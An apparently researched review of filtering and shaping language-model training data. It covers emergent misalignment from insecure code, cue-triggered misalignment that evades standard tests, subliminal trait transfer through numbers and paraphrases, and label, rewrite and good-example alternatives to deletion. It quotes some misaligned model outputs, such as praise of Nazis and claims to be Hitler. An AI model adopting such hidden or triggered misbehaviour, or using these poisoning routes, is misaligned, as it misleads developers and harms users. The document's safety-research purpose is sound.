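Glukhov and colleagues call it "fundamentally misguided" to rely on language models to detect forbidden content. They recommend security measures such as access controls, which is sensible for anyone facing determined attackers. But a trained detector can still be useful even though the problem is undecidable. The same theorem applies to malware detection, and antivirus companies use machine learning alongside other methods because it catches a great deal of malware.

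*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) derives limits on AI safeguards from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, and it explicitly counts the cleaning of training data among those safeguards. In the paper's version of the theorem, for any checker there is some truth that the checker cannot establish. This does not show how many web pages a filter will misjudge. It is also unclear whether the judgement a filter has to make, such as whether a page is abusive, resembles the mathematical statements that the theorem is about.

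Developers could make the opposite exaggeration and promise that a filter has removed every malicious program from a corpus and kept every harmless one. Rice's theorem rules out any general method of doing this for programs of unlimited size and memory, and no known method is practical for real programs. A developer can honestly claim to have deleted all the code, or can publish the filter's measured error rates.

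## Training examples whose effect depends on the request or on the model that wrote them

A filter for training data helps only if the content of a text predicts what a model will learn from it. Two sets of experiments found cases where the content did not predict this. In one, training on the same insecure code made a model broadly malicious or had almost no such effect, depending on what the user had asked for. In the other, a model developed a preference for owls after training on lists of numbers. The researchers fine-tuned existing models on a few thousand chosen examples, so it is uncertain how much of this applies to pretraining on web text.

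### The same code with two kinds of request

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The users had not asked for flaws, and the answers did not warn of them. Afterwards the model misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, praising Nazis, lying about facts and giving dangerous medical advice. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. A model is usually called misaligned when it acts against what its developers intended.

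They measured misalignment with eight open questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" In *Conditional misalignment*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) reported that 20% of answers were misaligned, and 65% when the questions contained cues from the coding examples.

Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control sets. The first paired the same requests with secure code. The second, the educational set, kept the insecure answers but changed the requests so that users asked for insecure code and gave a legitimate reason. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) gives examples of both kinds of request. One user wants a form for a user profile, while another wants the same form with "detectable security flaws" to test a security scanner. Other users say they are teaching a class. Neither control set made the models broadly misaligned.

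Betley and colleagues suggested that the difference comes from what the answer implies about whoever wrote it. A teacher's assistant may write flawed code for a class, but someone who hides flaws in an unsuspecting user's program probably means harm. A model that learns to imitate someone like that may learn to be malicious as well as to write flawed code.

The answers in the two sets are identical, but a filter that also read the request in each training example could easily tell the sets apart. Code on the web, however, often comes without a request.

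Training examples can also look fairly harmless and still cause misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that wrong advice in other fields had the same effect as insecure code, and that subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. Subtle errors are presumably also harder for a filter to catch. Another dataset paired questions about art, music and literature with eccentric answers that nobody would write a safety filter to delete, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Models trained on it also gave some misaligned answers.

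### Asking for the bad behaviour during training

A developer can change what a model learns from a training example by adding a request to it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) began each training example with an instruction to show the trait they did not want the model to keep, then left the instruction out when they tested the model. In a simple trial, they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Without the instruction, the model picked up both habits. When every example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English but still often used capitals.

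The instruction used for the insecure code was "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model still learned to write insecure code, but it almost never gave misaligned answers to other questions. The same instruction also worked on the eccentric tastes and on a set of examples about cheating at tasks.

Tan and colleagues explain this by surprise. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor. A model that has just read that it is evil already expects bad code, so the bad code gives it less reason to change its behaviour everywhere. Two further tests support this. An instruction that mentioned writing code, but not errors, did not prevent the misalignment. In the other test, they first taught a model that a character called Bob speaks Spanish, and "You are Bob" then worked much like the direct instruction about Spanish. (A similar test with a character called Alice, who writes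 in capitals, worked less well.)

On this account, the requests in the educational set are a natural form of inoculation. They make the insecure code unsurprising, so training on it puts little pressure on the model to become malicious.

### Misbehaviour that returns in a familiar setting

In April 2026 Dubiński and colleagues showed that the educational requests had sometimes hidden the misalignment instead of preventing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the educational set, and it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions. Then they put each question inside a message from someone preparing class materials. The message said that the answer was for legitimate purposes and would not intentionally contain errors. With this message, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Asked about gender roles, the model said in one answer that women belong in the kitchen.

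GPT-4.1 trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers in either setting, so the class message alone doesn't explain the result. But GPT-4o trained on the educational set gave misaligned answers at most 0.4% of the time with either of two such prompts. The original control therefore holds up well for GPT-4o but only partly for GPT-4.1.

The researchers found the same pattern when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. In the table, the cue for the mixed sets is an instruction to answer as a piece of Python text.

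| Model and training data | Misaligned answers without a cue | With a cue |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, insecure code only | 20% | 65% |
| GPT-4o, 90% insecure code and 10% conversation | under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4o, 20% insecure code and 80% conversation | under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o, insecure code, then 10,000 conversations | near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1, educational set | near 0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4.1, secure code | near 0% | near 0% |

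A small share of ordinary conversation was enough to make a model look safe in the standard test. Training on the conversations afterwards worked far better than mixing them in, but did not completely remove the problem.

Inoculation also failed to remove all the misalignment. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "evil assistant" instruction still gave misaligned answers under instructions as innocent as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Neither the original model nor one trained on secure code did so.

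A model can combine harmless training examples into something harmful. In one small example, researchers trained GPT-4.1 models on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that fit Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer. Each answer is harmless by itself, but the models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used the same unusual format as those 90.

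Dubiński and colleagues tried to keep a model from calling itself Hitler by inoculating it with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In most runs, the model then rarely or never called itself Hitler when it received no instruction. When it received the inoculation instruction again, it did so nearly every time. Some models even called themselves Hitler when told never to adopt unexpected characters. A developer who did not know what was in the training data would be unlikely to think of testing such instructions.

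Inoculation may still be worthwhile. Anthropic has reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90% in its own training, where the model learns from answers it wrote itself and reasons before answering. Dubiński and colleagues found that both conditions help. In one experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on false answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation instruction, it gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if it had written them itself. In a similar experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a change that included adding written reasoning to the training examples lowered the rate from 18.4% to 3.1%.

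### Predicting the effect from inside the model

If misalignment returns when a prompt resembles the training data, that resemblance should predict which prompts will bring it out. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* with 822 chat prompts that a model could plausibly answer harmfully. Before any fine-tuning, they recorded a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) for each prompt and measured how far these were from the average for the training prompts.

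After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the nearer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harm averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, where −1 would mean a perfect inverse ordering. Before fine-tuning, it averaged −0.07. The researchers correlated averages for groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest. Both choices make the relationship look stronger than it would for single prompts in a layer chosen beforehand.

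Distance also barely predicted how small changes in wording affected harmfulness. Adding a random word or word fragment to the end of a question left its meaning nearly intact but could make the answer much more or less harmful. Distance therefore seems to be a fair guide to risky subjects but a poor one to risky phrasings.

The format of the training examples also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote the same content as either advice or code, and found that the code version produced about half as much misalignment on average. They suggest this is because the test questions look more like requests for advice. Models they instructed to be evil showed no consistent link between distance and harm, which they take as evidence against the idea that the model simply takes on an evil personality. Their training sets did not include the educational one, so they leave open whether a stated purpose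 works by removing the suggestion of malice or by moving the examples away from ordinary questions.

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the training examples responsible for a model's harmful answers. For each example, they computed the gradient, which describes how training on that example would change the model's parameters. They then compared it with the gradients of harmful answers that a misaligned model had given to questions unrelated to code. An example of insecure code matched the harmful answers better than a secure one 60% of the time for a Qwen model and 87% of the time for a Mistral model, compared with 50% expected by chance.

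That is well short of a reliable filter, at least for Qwen. The researchers also used models that had already become misaligned, and did not compare insecure code with the educational set. But a rough ranking may be enough for cleaning a large dataset. The researchers removed the 20% of 939,343 fine-tuning examples that best matched unsafe answers. Models trained on the rest were up to 22% less vulnerable to one automated attack. This was a larger improvement than the researchers got by having a language model judge the content of each example.

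Reddy and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment in which fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples chosen by their gradients raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. A toxicity classifier would have passed all the chosen examples, which were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions.

### Preferences hidden in numbers

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that they had transferred a trait from one model to another through text with no visible connection to it, an effect they named subliminal learning. They told a "teacher" model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait, then fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the same model, on the rest.

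*You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Broadly misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after Cloud and colleagues had filtered out numbers with unpleasant associations. Traits also passed through computer code and written reasoning about maths.

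### One small step from a shared starting point

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that partly explains this. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) states it as follows: if a student starts from the same parameters as its teacher, one sufficiently small step of gradient descent on any output of the teacher moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the training inputs. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) gives the central calculation.

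Let θ₀ be the shared starting parameters, and let θ₀ + Δ be the teacher's parameters after it has acquired the trait. If Δ is small, the teacher's outputs on the training inputs differ from those of the starting model by about *J*Δ. The matrix *J* records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. A student at θ₀ that takes one small gradient step to match the teacher's outputs moves in the direction

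δ ∝ *J*ᵀ*J*Δ

To see whether this is towards the teacher, multiply it by the teacher's own change:

Δ · δ ∝ Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = ‖*J*Δ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the student's first step never points away from the teacher. It points at least partly towards the teacher whenever the trait affects the outputs on these inputs. If the teacher acquired its trait through a small gradient step, the student's step also moves the student towards the trait. The argument holds even if the outputs never mention owls.

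A hypothetical model with two parameters shows how weak the guarantee can be. The first parameter controls the liking for owls and is 1 higher in the teacher than in the student. The second has nothing to do with owls. On one number prompt, the output rises by 0.1 for each unit of the first parameter and by 1 for each unit of the second, so the teacher's output is 0.1 higher than the student's. The smallest change that closes this gap adds about 0.01 to the student's first parameter and 0.1 to its second. The student then matches the teacher exactly on this prompt but has acquired only about 1% of the teacher's extra liking for owls.

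Now suppose there is a second prompt, where the output changes by 0.1 and −1 instead. The only way to match the teacher on both prompts is to raise the first parameter by 1 and leave the second alone, which transfers the whole trait. Much more can be learned about the teacher from a varied set of outputs than from any single one.

The theorem assumes that the student imitates the teacher's outputs, that both models start from the same initial parameters, and that the steps are small. If the student starts from different parameters, they affect its outputs differently, and the product above can be negative. The theorem also covers only the first step, but real fine-tuning takes many.

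*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) tests what happens after the first training step. The teacher was a small network that had learned to recognise handwritten digits and had three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The student learned only to copy these extra outputs, on images of random noise, yet it then recognised 55% of real digits, compared with about 10% for guessing. On 78% of the steps, the student's updates pointed slightly in the direction that improves digit recognition. When the researchers removed that component from each update, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student copied the extra outputs as well as before.

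The small effects of many examples can add up to a large one, but they can also be close to zero. Zhang and Chen taught networks that recognised both digits and clothes to confuse trousers with sandals, then trained students to copy only the networks' outputs for digits. Students that were convolutional networks, a common design, picked up essentially none of the confusion. A very narrow network of a simpler kind picked up about 41% of it, and wider ones picked up less.

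### Paraphrases that kept the meaning

Number sequences are unusual training text, so Gisler and colleagues used ordinary English sentences and controlled their meaning. A teacher model with a preference for a particular animal paraphrased 1,000 sentences on other subjects, such as microscopes. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and the researchers kept only the most faithful. They also removed any that contained words connected with the animal. Then they fine-tuned a student model on 10,000 paraphrases and compared it with one trained on paraphrases from a teacher without a preferred animal.

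The student's preference for dolphins was 19.1 percentage points higher than in the comparison, and its preference for eagles was 11.1 points higher. Its preferences for elephants and wolves rose by less than 3 points, and the 3.6-point rise for owls could have been chance.

The researchers then gave the dolphin-loving teacher sentences that disparaged dolphins, for example as bullies of other sea creatures. The student trained on this teacher's faithful paraphrases still showed a preference for dolphins 18.1 points higher than the comparison's, and the figure for eagles was 12.8 points. Paraphrases of the same insults by the neutral teacher had no clear effect on the student's preference, so constant mention of the animals doesn't explain the result. The dolphin-loving teacher also doesn't seem to have toned the insults down, since a second check found softened or reversed sentiment in only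 0.3% of the dolphin paraphrases that had passed the filter.

A content filter would thus have classified these sentences as evidence against the preference they taught. The study covers only animal preferences and one small model, GPT-4.1 nano. Its error margins reflect variation among the 50 test questions, not among repeated training runs, so they may be too narrow. No human systematically checked the paraphrases, and both automatic judges may have missed some slight difference in meaning.

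### When the trait does not transfer

Subliminal learning usually fails when the teacher and student come from different base models. Gisler and colleagues mention one report of transfer between models, but the filtered text in that case still contained associations with the trait, so ordinary learning could explain the transfer.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) gives a likely reason why the effect depends on which model wrote the examples. Telling a model to love cats has nearly the same effect as adding a fixed vector, called a steering vector, to its internal activations. The vector changes what the model says about cats and also slightly shifts which numbers it writes. A student model that learns to reproduce this shift acquires a similar vector and becomes fond of cats too. In a different base model, the same shift in numbers corresponds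 to something else. When the researchers added vectors for various traits to OLMo, it became worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen models with the same traits.

This also helps explain why preferences for some animals do not transfer. Adding the vector did not make the model prefer raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs, and students did not learn these preferences from numbers either.

Subliminal learning does not always occur, even when the teacher and student share a base model. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports a strong effect in Qwen, a weaker one in Google's Gemma and essentially none in Mistral's Ministral. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) notes that shuffling the numbers destroys the signal, and that paraphrasing can too. The paraphrasing result need not conflict with the dolphin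 experiment, because there the teacher that loved dolphins wrote the paraphrases itself.

The method of fine-tuning may matter most for pretraining. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small set of added ones. Neither Blank and colleagues nor Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning when they trained all of a language model's parameters. Nief and colleagues also found that the trait could disappear if the instructions at the start of a conversation differed between training and testing. They conclude that subliminal learning is an unstable way to pass on behaviour.

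Calling the effect an artifact is probably too strong in general, since Kitkana and Arora trained every parameter of their digit network and still saw a large effect. But for language models, the evidence so far favours that explanation.

### Finding a trait without knowing what to look for

In October 2026, Egan and colleagues published a defence against subliminal learning that, unlike most, does not require the developer to know which trait to look for. They had one teacher model write datasets for ten tasks, such as continuing lists of names, solving maths problems and summarising news. They then fine-tuned the same base model separately on each dataset and recorded how each run changed its parameters.

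Their idea is that a hidden trait should change the model in much the same way every time, while useful skills vary with the task. They calculate the average change, Δ̄, and a matrix *S* that records how much the changes vary between tasks. Their estimate of the trait's direction is

*û* ∝ *S*⁻¹Δ̄

In the simplest case, this divides the average change in each direction by its variance, so a small, consistent change can get more weight than a large, variable one. For example, a trait that contributes 1 on average with a variance of 0.01 gets a weight of 100, while a skill that contributes 5 on average with a variance of 4 gets a weight of only 1.25.

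Egan and colleagues then took a dataset they had not used for the estimate and removed this direction from the change it had produced in the student. The student no longer favoured the animal and did the task about as well as before. When they moved the model very far along the same line, it began to mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, and even when asked for its least favourite animal. From this, an investigator could learn which animal was involved, but not whether the teacher had liked it.

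The method always produces some direction, even when there is no hidden trait, so somebody has to inspect the result. It also works only if the trait shows up consistently across tasks. The experiments made this more likely by giving the teacher the same instruction every time, and they covered only one Qwen model with LoRA. Most importantly for filtering, the developer needs several datasets from the same teacher, which are available to a company that generates its own training data but not to someone who downloads web pages of unknown origin.

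### From fine-tuning to pretraining

In the owl experiment, what the student learns depends on the whole dataset and on the student model, not on who wrote the text. If a person happened to type exactly the same numbers, training the same student on them would have the same effect. Knowing the author still helps predict that effect, because a teacher built on the same base model as the student is likely to produce patterns that the student will pick up.

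This makes hidden transfer from ordinary web text fairly unlikely. A developer normally starts pretraining from random parameters, not from those of the models whose writing is on the web, and then trains all the parameters. The theorem doesn't apply to models that start from such unrelated parameters, and the experiments with language models found no effect when all the parameters were trained. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that small Pythia models became better at passing a trait to copies of themselves as pretraining went on. But that result concerns how pretraining prepares a model for later subliminal learning, not whether the model picks up hidden traits from its pretraining corpus.

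The risk is more realistic when a developer trains a model further on text written by a closely related model, such as an earlier version or a copy with different instructions. Even then, the results for full fine-tuning suggest that the effect may be weak.

Emergent misalignment is harder to judge. In the experiments, the model learned from thousands of answers presented as its own, whereas a web page usually shows what somebody else wrote. Reddy and colleagues describe work that traced the features behind emergent misalignment to pretraining documents. It found that artificial request-and-answer structure, or phrasing typical of a model, seemed to matter for passing these features on. If so, a flawed program on a programming forum may be much less harmful to train on than the same program given as an assistant's answer.

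Insecure code also makes up a far smaller share of a web corpus than of any of these training sets. Dubiński and colleagues still found misalignment when it was 5% of the mixture and the prompt contained a cue. They think harmful examples in pretraining data might likewise produce a model that misbehaves only in certain settings, but they did not test this by pretraining a model. A direct test would be to pretrain several models on the same insecure code, with and without an explanation of its purpose, and compare them after identical fine-tuning. In related experiments, researchers have labelled or rewritten pretraining text to supply missing context.

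Gisler and colleagues suggest recording which model wrote a text and testing that model directly for bad behaviour. A developer can do this for data it generates itself, but anonymous web text usually has no such record, and a reader often cannot tell whether a model wrote it.

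## Keeping harmful text and supplying its context

Developers can leave harmful text in the training data and label it, rewrite it or add better examples alongside it. In experiments with small language models, each of these methods made models safer than deleting the text did. But a model still learns from text that stays in the data, which is a serious drawback when the facts themselves are dangerous.

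### The cost of deleting toxic text

Much of the evidence that deletion has drawbacks comes from *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023). Longpre, Yauney and colleagues trained 28 models, each with 1.5 billion parameters, on different selections of text. To test toxicity filters, they took a version of C4 that had not been filtered with the word list, scored every document with Perspective API and deleted those above a threshold. They also tested the word list and an "inverse" filter that deleted the least toxic documents. The table shows how each model differed from one trained on all the text.

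| Filter | Text kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse filter | 92% | +15.6% | +1.4% | +1.7% |
| Threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0% | −0.7% | +0.2% |
| Threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8% | −1.6% | −1.2% |
| Threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0% | −1.8% | −2.0% |
| Threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1% | −5.2% | −2.7% |
| C4 word list | 79% | −25.6% | −1.8% | – |

A filter threshold of 0.5 seems a good compromise for a chatbot, because it cut toxic output by a third and recognition of toxic text by less than 2%. The strictest filter reduced recognition more, mostly on two sets of hateful sentences that people had written to fool classifiers, where scores fell from 89.0 to 82.1 and from 84.2 to 75.6. Scores on the other two sets fell by less than two points. With the strictest filter, a moderation tool would therefore get worse mostly at recognizing the hard cases.

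The strictest filter also deleted 39% of the text, and the researchers note that less data may explain some of the poorer answers. Less data can't explain why the inverse filter, which also deleted text, improved both recognition and answers. The reduction in toxic output is probably somewhat exaggerated, since the researchers used Perspective API both to select the training text and to score the results.

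Filtering training data for quality raised toxic output by 7 to 11%. Books are one likely reason, because they are well written but contain a lot of swearing and sex.

### Adding text from 4chan

A model that writes more toxic text after pretraining may still be easier to correct. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this with models of one billion parameters. They trained each on about 20 billion tokens of C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for abuse, varying its share from 0 to 25% of the total.

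They then tried several corrections, including steering, which pushes the model's internal activations, as it writes, away from the direction associated with toxic text. The table compares the model trained only on C4 with the one trained on 10% 4chan. Toxicity runs from 0 to 100, and loss measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text.

| Correction | Toxicity, C4 only | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, C4 only | Loss, 10% 4chan |
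|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on good answers | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Fine-tuning on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

The toxicity of 2.6 under strong steering is less impressive than it looks because loss rose from 2.62 to 3.23, which means the typical probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by almost half. Weak steering is better evidence because it made the 4chan model less toxic than strong steering made the other model, and did much less damage.

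Li and colleagues explain the result by how models store concepts. A model has more concepts to represent than it has dimensions, so their directions overlap. If *v*ᵢ is the direction of concept *i*, scaled to length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

An entanglement value of 0 means that a concept has a direction to itself, and 1 means that it shares a line with another concept. The researchers trained a toy model to store 12 patterns in four dimensions. Patterns that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the others, and adding examples of them reduced their entanglement. If toxicity is entangled with something innocent, such as informality, pushing a model away from one also pushes it away from the other.

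The evidence for this in the real models is weaker. With 25% 4chan text in the training data, simple classifiers based on the model's activations recognised toxic text more accurately, but only by about one percentage point on average. The gain was larger in some of the most accurate parts of the network, which matters because steering uses only the most accurate parts.

Steering helped most when about 10% of the training data came from 4chan, well above the 2 to 4% of pages in web corpora that Mendu and colleagues estimated to be toxic. C4 had also already been filtered. The experiment therefore shows that adding concentrated abuse to a clean corpus can help, but it doesn't quite show that ordinary filtering hurts. Without a correction, adding the 4chan data also makes the model more toxic.

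### Marking sentences as good or bad

A developer can also tell a model during pretraining which text is undesirable. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, used a toxicity classifier to put a "good" or "bad" marker before every sentence. Ordinary pretraining teaches a model the probability of a sentence *x* given the earlier text. With a marker *c*, the model learns

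p(*x* | *c*, earlier text)

The model learns from both kinds of sentence, and also learns which marker goes with each kind. When people use the model, the developer starts its output with the "good" marker.

This method, called conditional training, lowered the average toxicity score of a model's writing from 0.0141 to 0.0011. It reduced toxicity more than filtering did, and kept the model's predictions closer to those of GPT-3, a much more capable model. Filtering did better on one of the three tasks, writing Python code in a standard style. Adding the markers only during later fine-tuning reduced toxicity much less. The models had just 124 million parameters, and the classifier that assigned the markers also scored the results, so the size of the improvement is a rough guide at best.

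Marking does not remove the error floor, because a classifier still has to decide which sentences are bad. But wrongly marking a harmless sentence does less damage than deleting it, since a model can still learn from the sentence. In the invented corpus of a million passages, the ambiguous group was harmful 20% of the time, so a filter that weighed both errors equally should keep it. Suppose that wrongly marking a passage did a fifth as much damage as wrongly deleting it, and that marking worked as well as deletion against real harm. Elkan's threshold would then fall from one half to 0.2 / (0.2 + 1), or about 17%. The group's 20% is above that threshold, so the developer should mark it.

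Wrong markers can still do damage. If a classifier marks affectionate uses of a reclaimed slur as bad, a model steered towards "good" text will probably avoid writing that way, even for people who write that way themselves.

### Rewriting harmful pages

Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) combined markers with new text in *Safety Pretraining*. They scored web pages for harm from 0 to 5. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model rewrote pages scoring 1 to 3 as classroom lessons, podcasts and other formats that explain why the material is sensitive. It also helped turn pages scoring 4 or 5 into articles with a moral lesson, based on dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request.

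In one published example, a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, was rewritten as a conversation in which a parent explains lynching to a child. The original page was already factual, and noted that such postcards were popular souvenirs. The published part of the conversation leaves out the souvenirs, the city and the year. Rewriting can therefore lose information too, and here it added moral context but removed historical context.

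The researchers trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on different combinations of this material. They taught all the models to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned them on school maths problems, which tends to weaken refusal training. The table shows the share of harmful requests that succeeded after the maths fine-tuning.

| Pretraining data | Successful requests |
|---|---|
| Unaltered text | 38.8% |
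| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Those pages and rewritten ones | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same, with markers | about 8% |

For the last row, the researchers scattered a warning marker through harmful text during pretraining. As the model wrote, a search procedure repeatedly discarded the half of the candidate continuations most likely to lead to the marker. When they introduced the marker only in fine-tuning, about 30% of requests still succeeded.

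Maini and colleagues conclude that filtering alone increases risk, because a model that never saw unsafe text does not learn how to respond to it. That is plausible, but their filter was extreme: it deleted even mildly sensitive pages, and their comparison does not include a model trained with only the worst pages removed. Much of the improvement also comes from refusals and moral lessons, which a developer could add to a filtered corpus. The drop from 43.8% to 33.6% is the fairest test of rewriting against deletion.

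Rewriting takes a lot of compute relative to training a small model. Generating the 100 billion tokens of rewritten text would have taken roughly a quarter of the compute needed to train a 1.7-billion-parameter model on 600 billion tokens. For a model a hundred times larger trained on the same text, that share would be a fraction of a percent.

### When to begin

A model might benefit from learning basic language before it learns about harmful subjects, as children usually do. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested this with the same kind of model and the same rewritten text, refusals and markers. They trained three models on only safe pages for the first 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens, then added the new material. They trained a fourth model on only safe pages.

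With ordinary text generation, the models that started at 20% or 60% were the safest straight after pretraining, and the model trained only on safe pages was the least safe. After fine-tuning on maths, starting at about 20% worked best. With the search procedure that avoids the warning marker, starting at once usually worked best, perhaps because the model then had longer to learn what the marker meant. Under an automated attack, however, models using this procedure were more robust if they had started at 20% or 60% than if they had started at once.

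The best schedule therefore depends on how people will run the model, which a developer may not know before training. Starting later also means using less of the new material, so the experiment does not fully separate timing from quantity. Sam and colleagues point out that more material did not consistently make models safer, which suggests that timing has some effect of its own.

Deletion also seems to have reduced the models' knowledge. The model trained with rewritten text from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the one trained only on safe pages. Their average scores across seven tests of ability were much closer, at 37.2% and 36.1%.

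### Good examples of AI behaviour

*Alignment Pretraining* makes a similar case about text on AI itself. If most stories about AI describe machines that deceive people, a model told that it is an AI may predict that it should deceive people too. The researchers trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and gave them scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Deleting nearly all discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%. When the researchers kept that discussion and added invented documents about AI systems behaving well, which made up about 1% of the data, the rate fell to 9%.

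The researchers had written those documents for the same scenarios, so the 9% figure overstates the benefit. But on 1,503 questions without matching documents, the three rates were 40%, 22% and 6%, so the models had learned something more general. After further training to be helpful and safe, and when instructed to be both, the model with added examples still chose badly 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training gave most of the benefit, so a developer can try this without retraining from scratch. It lowered average scores on tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

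The researchers prefer adding good examples to deleting bad ones partly because the filtered model is probably ignorant of the risks. Their documents often describe an AI system that considers a harmful action and rejects it, whereas the filtered model has hardly read about such choices. A model that knows little about how AI systems go wrong would also be a poor adviser to people who study or regulate them. (Inoculation prompting likewise gives a model an explanation for bad behaviour instead of hiding it.)

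Choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well through a long task. The added examples also did not prevent emergent misalignment in the researchers' tests. Deletion still had a sizeable effect of its own, and the researchers accept that it may be the right choice for some material, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning.

### Knowledge that a label does not remove

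Rathi and Radford give the main argument against keeping harmful text. Pretraining gives a model abilities more or less indiscriminately, and later training mostly determines which ones it shows. Once learned, an ability is extremely hard to remove, and people can bring it out again with a clever prompt or a little fine-tuning.

Conditional training marks sentences as good or bad and teaches a model to write both kinds, so someone who can choose the marker can presumably ask for the bad kind. Maini and colleagues' search procedure runs while the model is writing, so anyone who has downloaded the model can switch it off. Their fine-tuning test used harmless maths problems, which is a much weaker challenge than fine-tuning on examples an attacker has picked to restore a particular ability.

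How much this matters depends on the text. A model that knows how to insult people gives users little they did not already have. But a method for making a pathogen more infectious is dangerous however many warnings surround it, and it remains dangerous in a rewrite that preserves the facts. Removing the method and keeping only the warning is safer, but that is a form of deletion. By contrast, models trained on data filtered by topic scored close to chance on the hardest version of a weapons test.

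Some harmful material is not worth keeping. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers share filters that remove child sexual abuse material and instructions for biological weapons, since no developer benefits from having either in its data. It also warns that experiments with pretraining data are expensive, slow and prone to error.

Developers can combine deletion with later safety training. Reflection removed sexual material from the data for its Beam model and removed or blacked out personal details. It then trained a separate safety model from the same starting point, and taught the final model to imitate both the safety model and a more capable model. Blacking out a phone number is a useful compromise because the rest of the page stays in the data.

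### Unsafe pictures from safe images

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, May 2026) shows how much harm can remain in image generators after thorough deletion. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on up to 8 million images, most of them made by other AI systems, and varied only how many were unsafe. They then gave each resulting model 10,000 prompts, including 9,000 attempts to get an unsafe picture.

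When 9.6% of the training images were unsafe, 26.4% of the generated images were unsafe. The rate fell to 20.6% when 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, and was still 16.6% after the researchers removed every image their classifier had flagged. On the 1,000 innocent prompts, the rate was about 1% regardless of the training data.

The classifier may have missed some unsafe images, so the researchers removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged. This cut another 14.7% of the collection, but 13.6% of the generated pictures were still unsafe. Training on real web images, including photographs, that had passed the original filter gave an unsafe rate of 23.1%. Part of the remaining problem came from the component that interprets the prompt, which other people had trained beforehand. Replacing it with a version designed for safety reduced the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%.

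Friedrich and colleagues suggest that the model combines safe parts into unsafe pictures. A model that can draw people, knives and red liquid can presumably draw a stabbing. They reached this explanation mostly by ruling out others, so it is likely but not proved.

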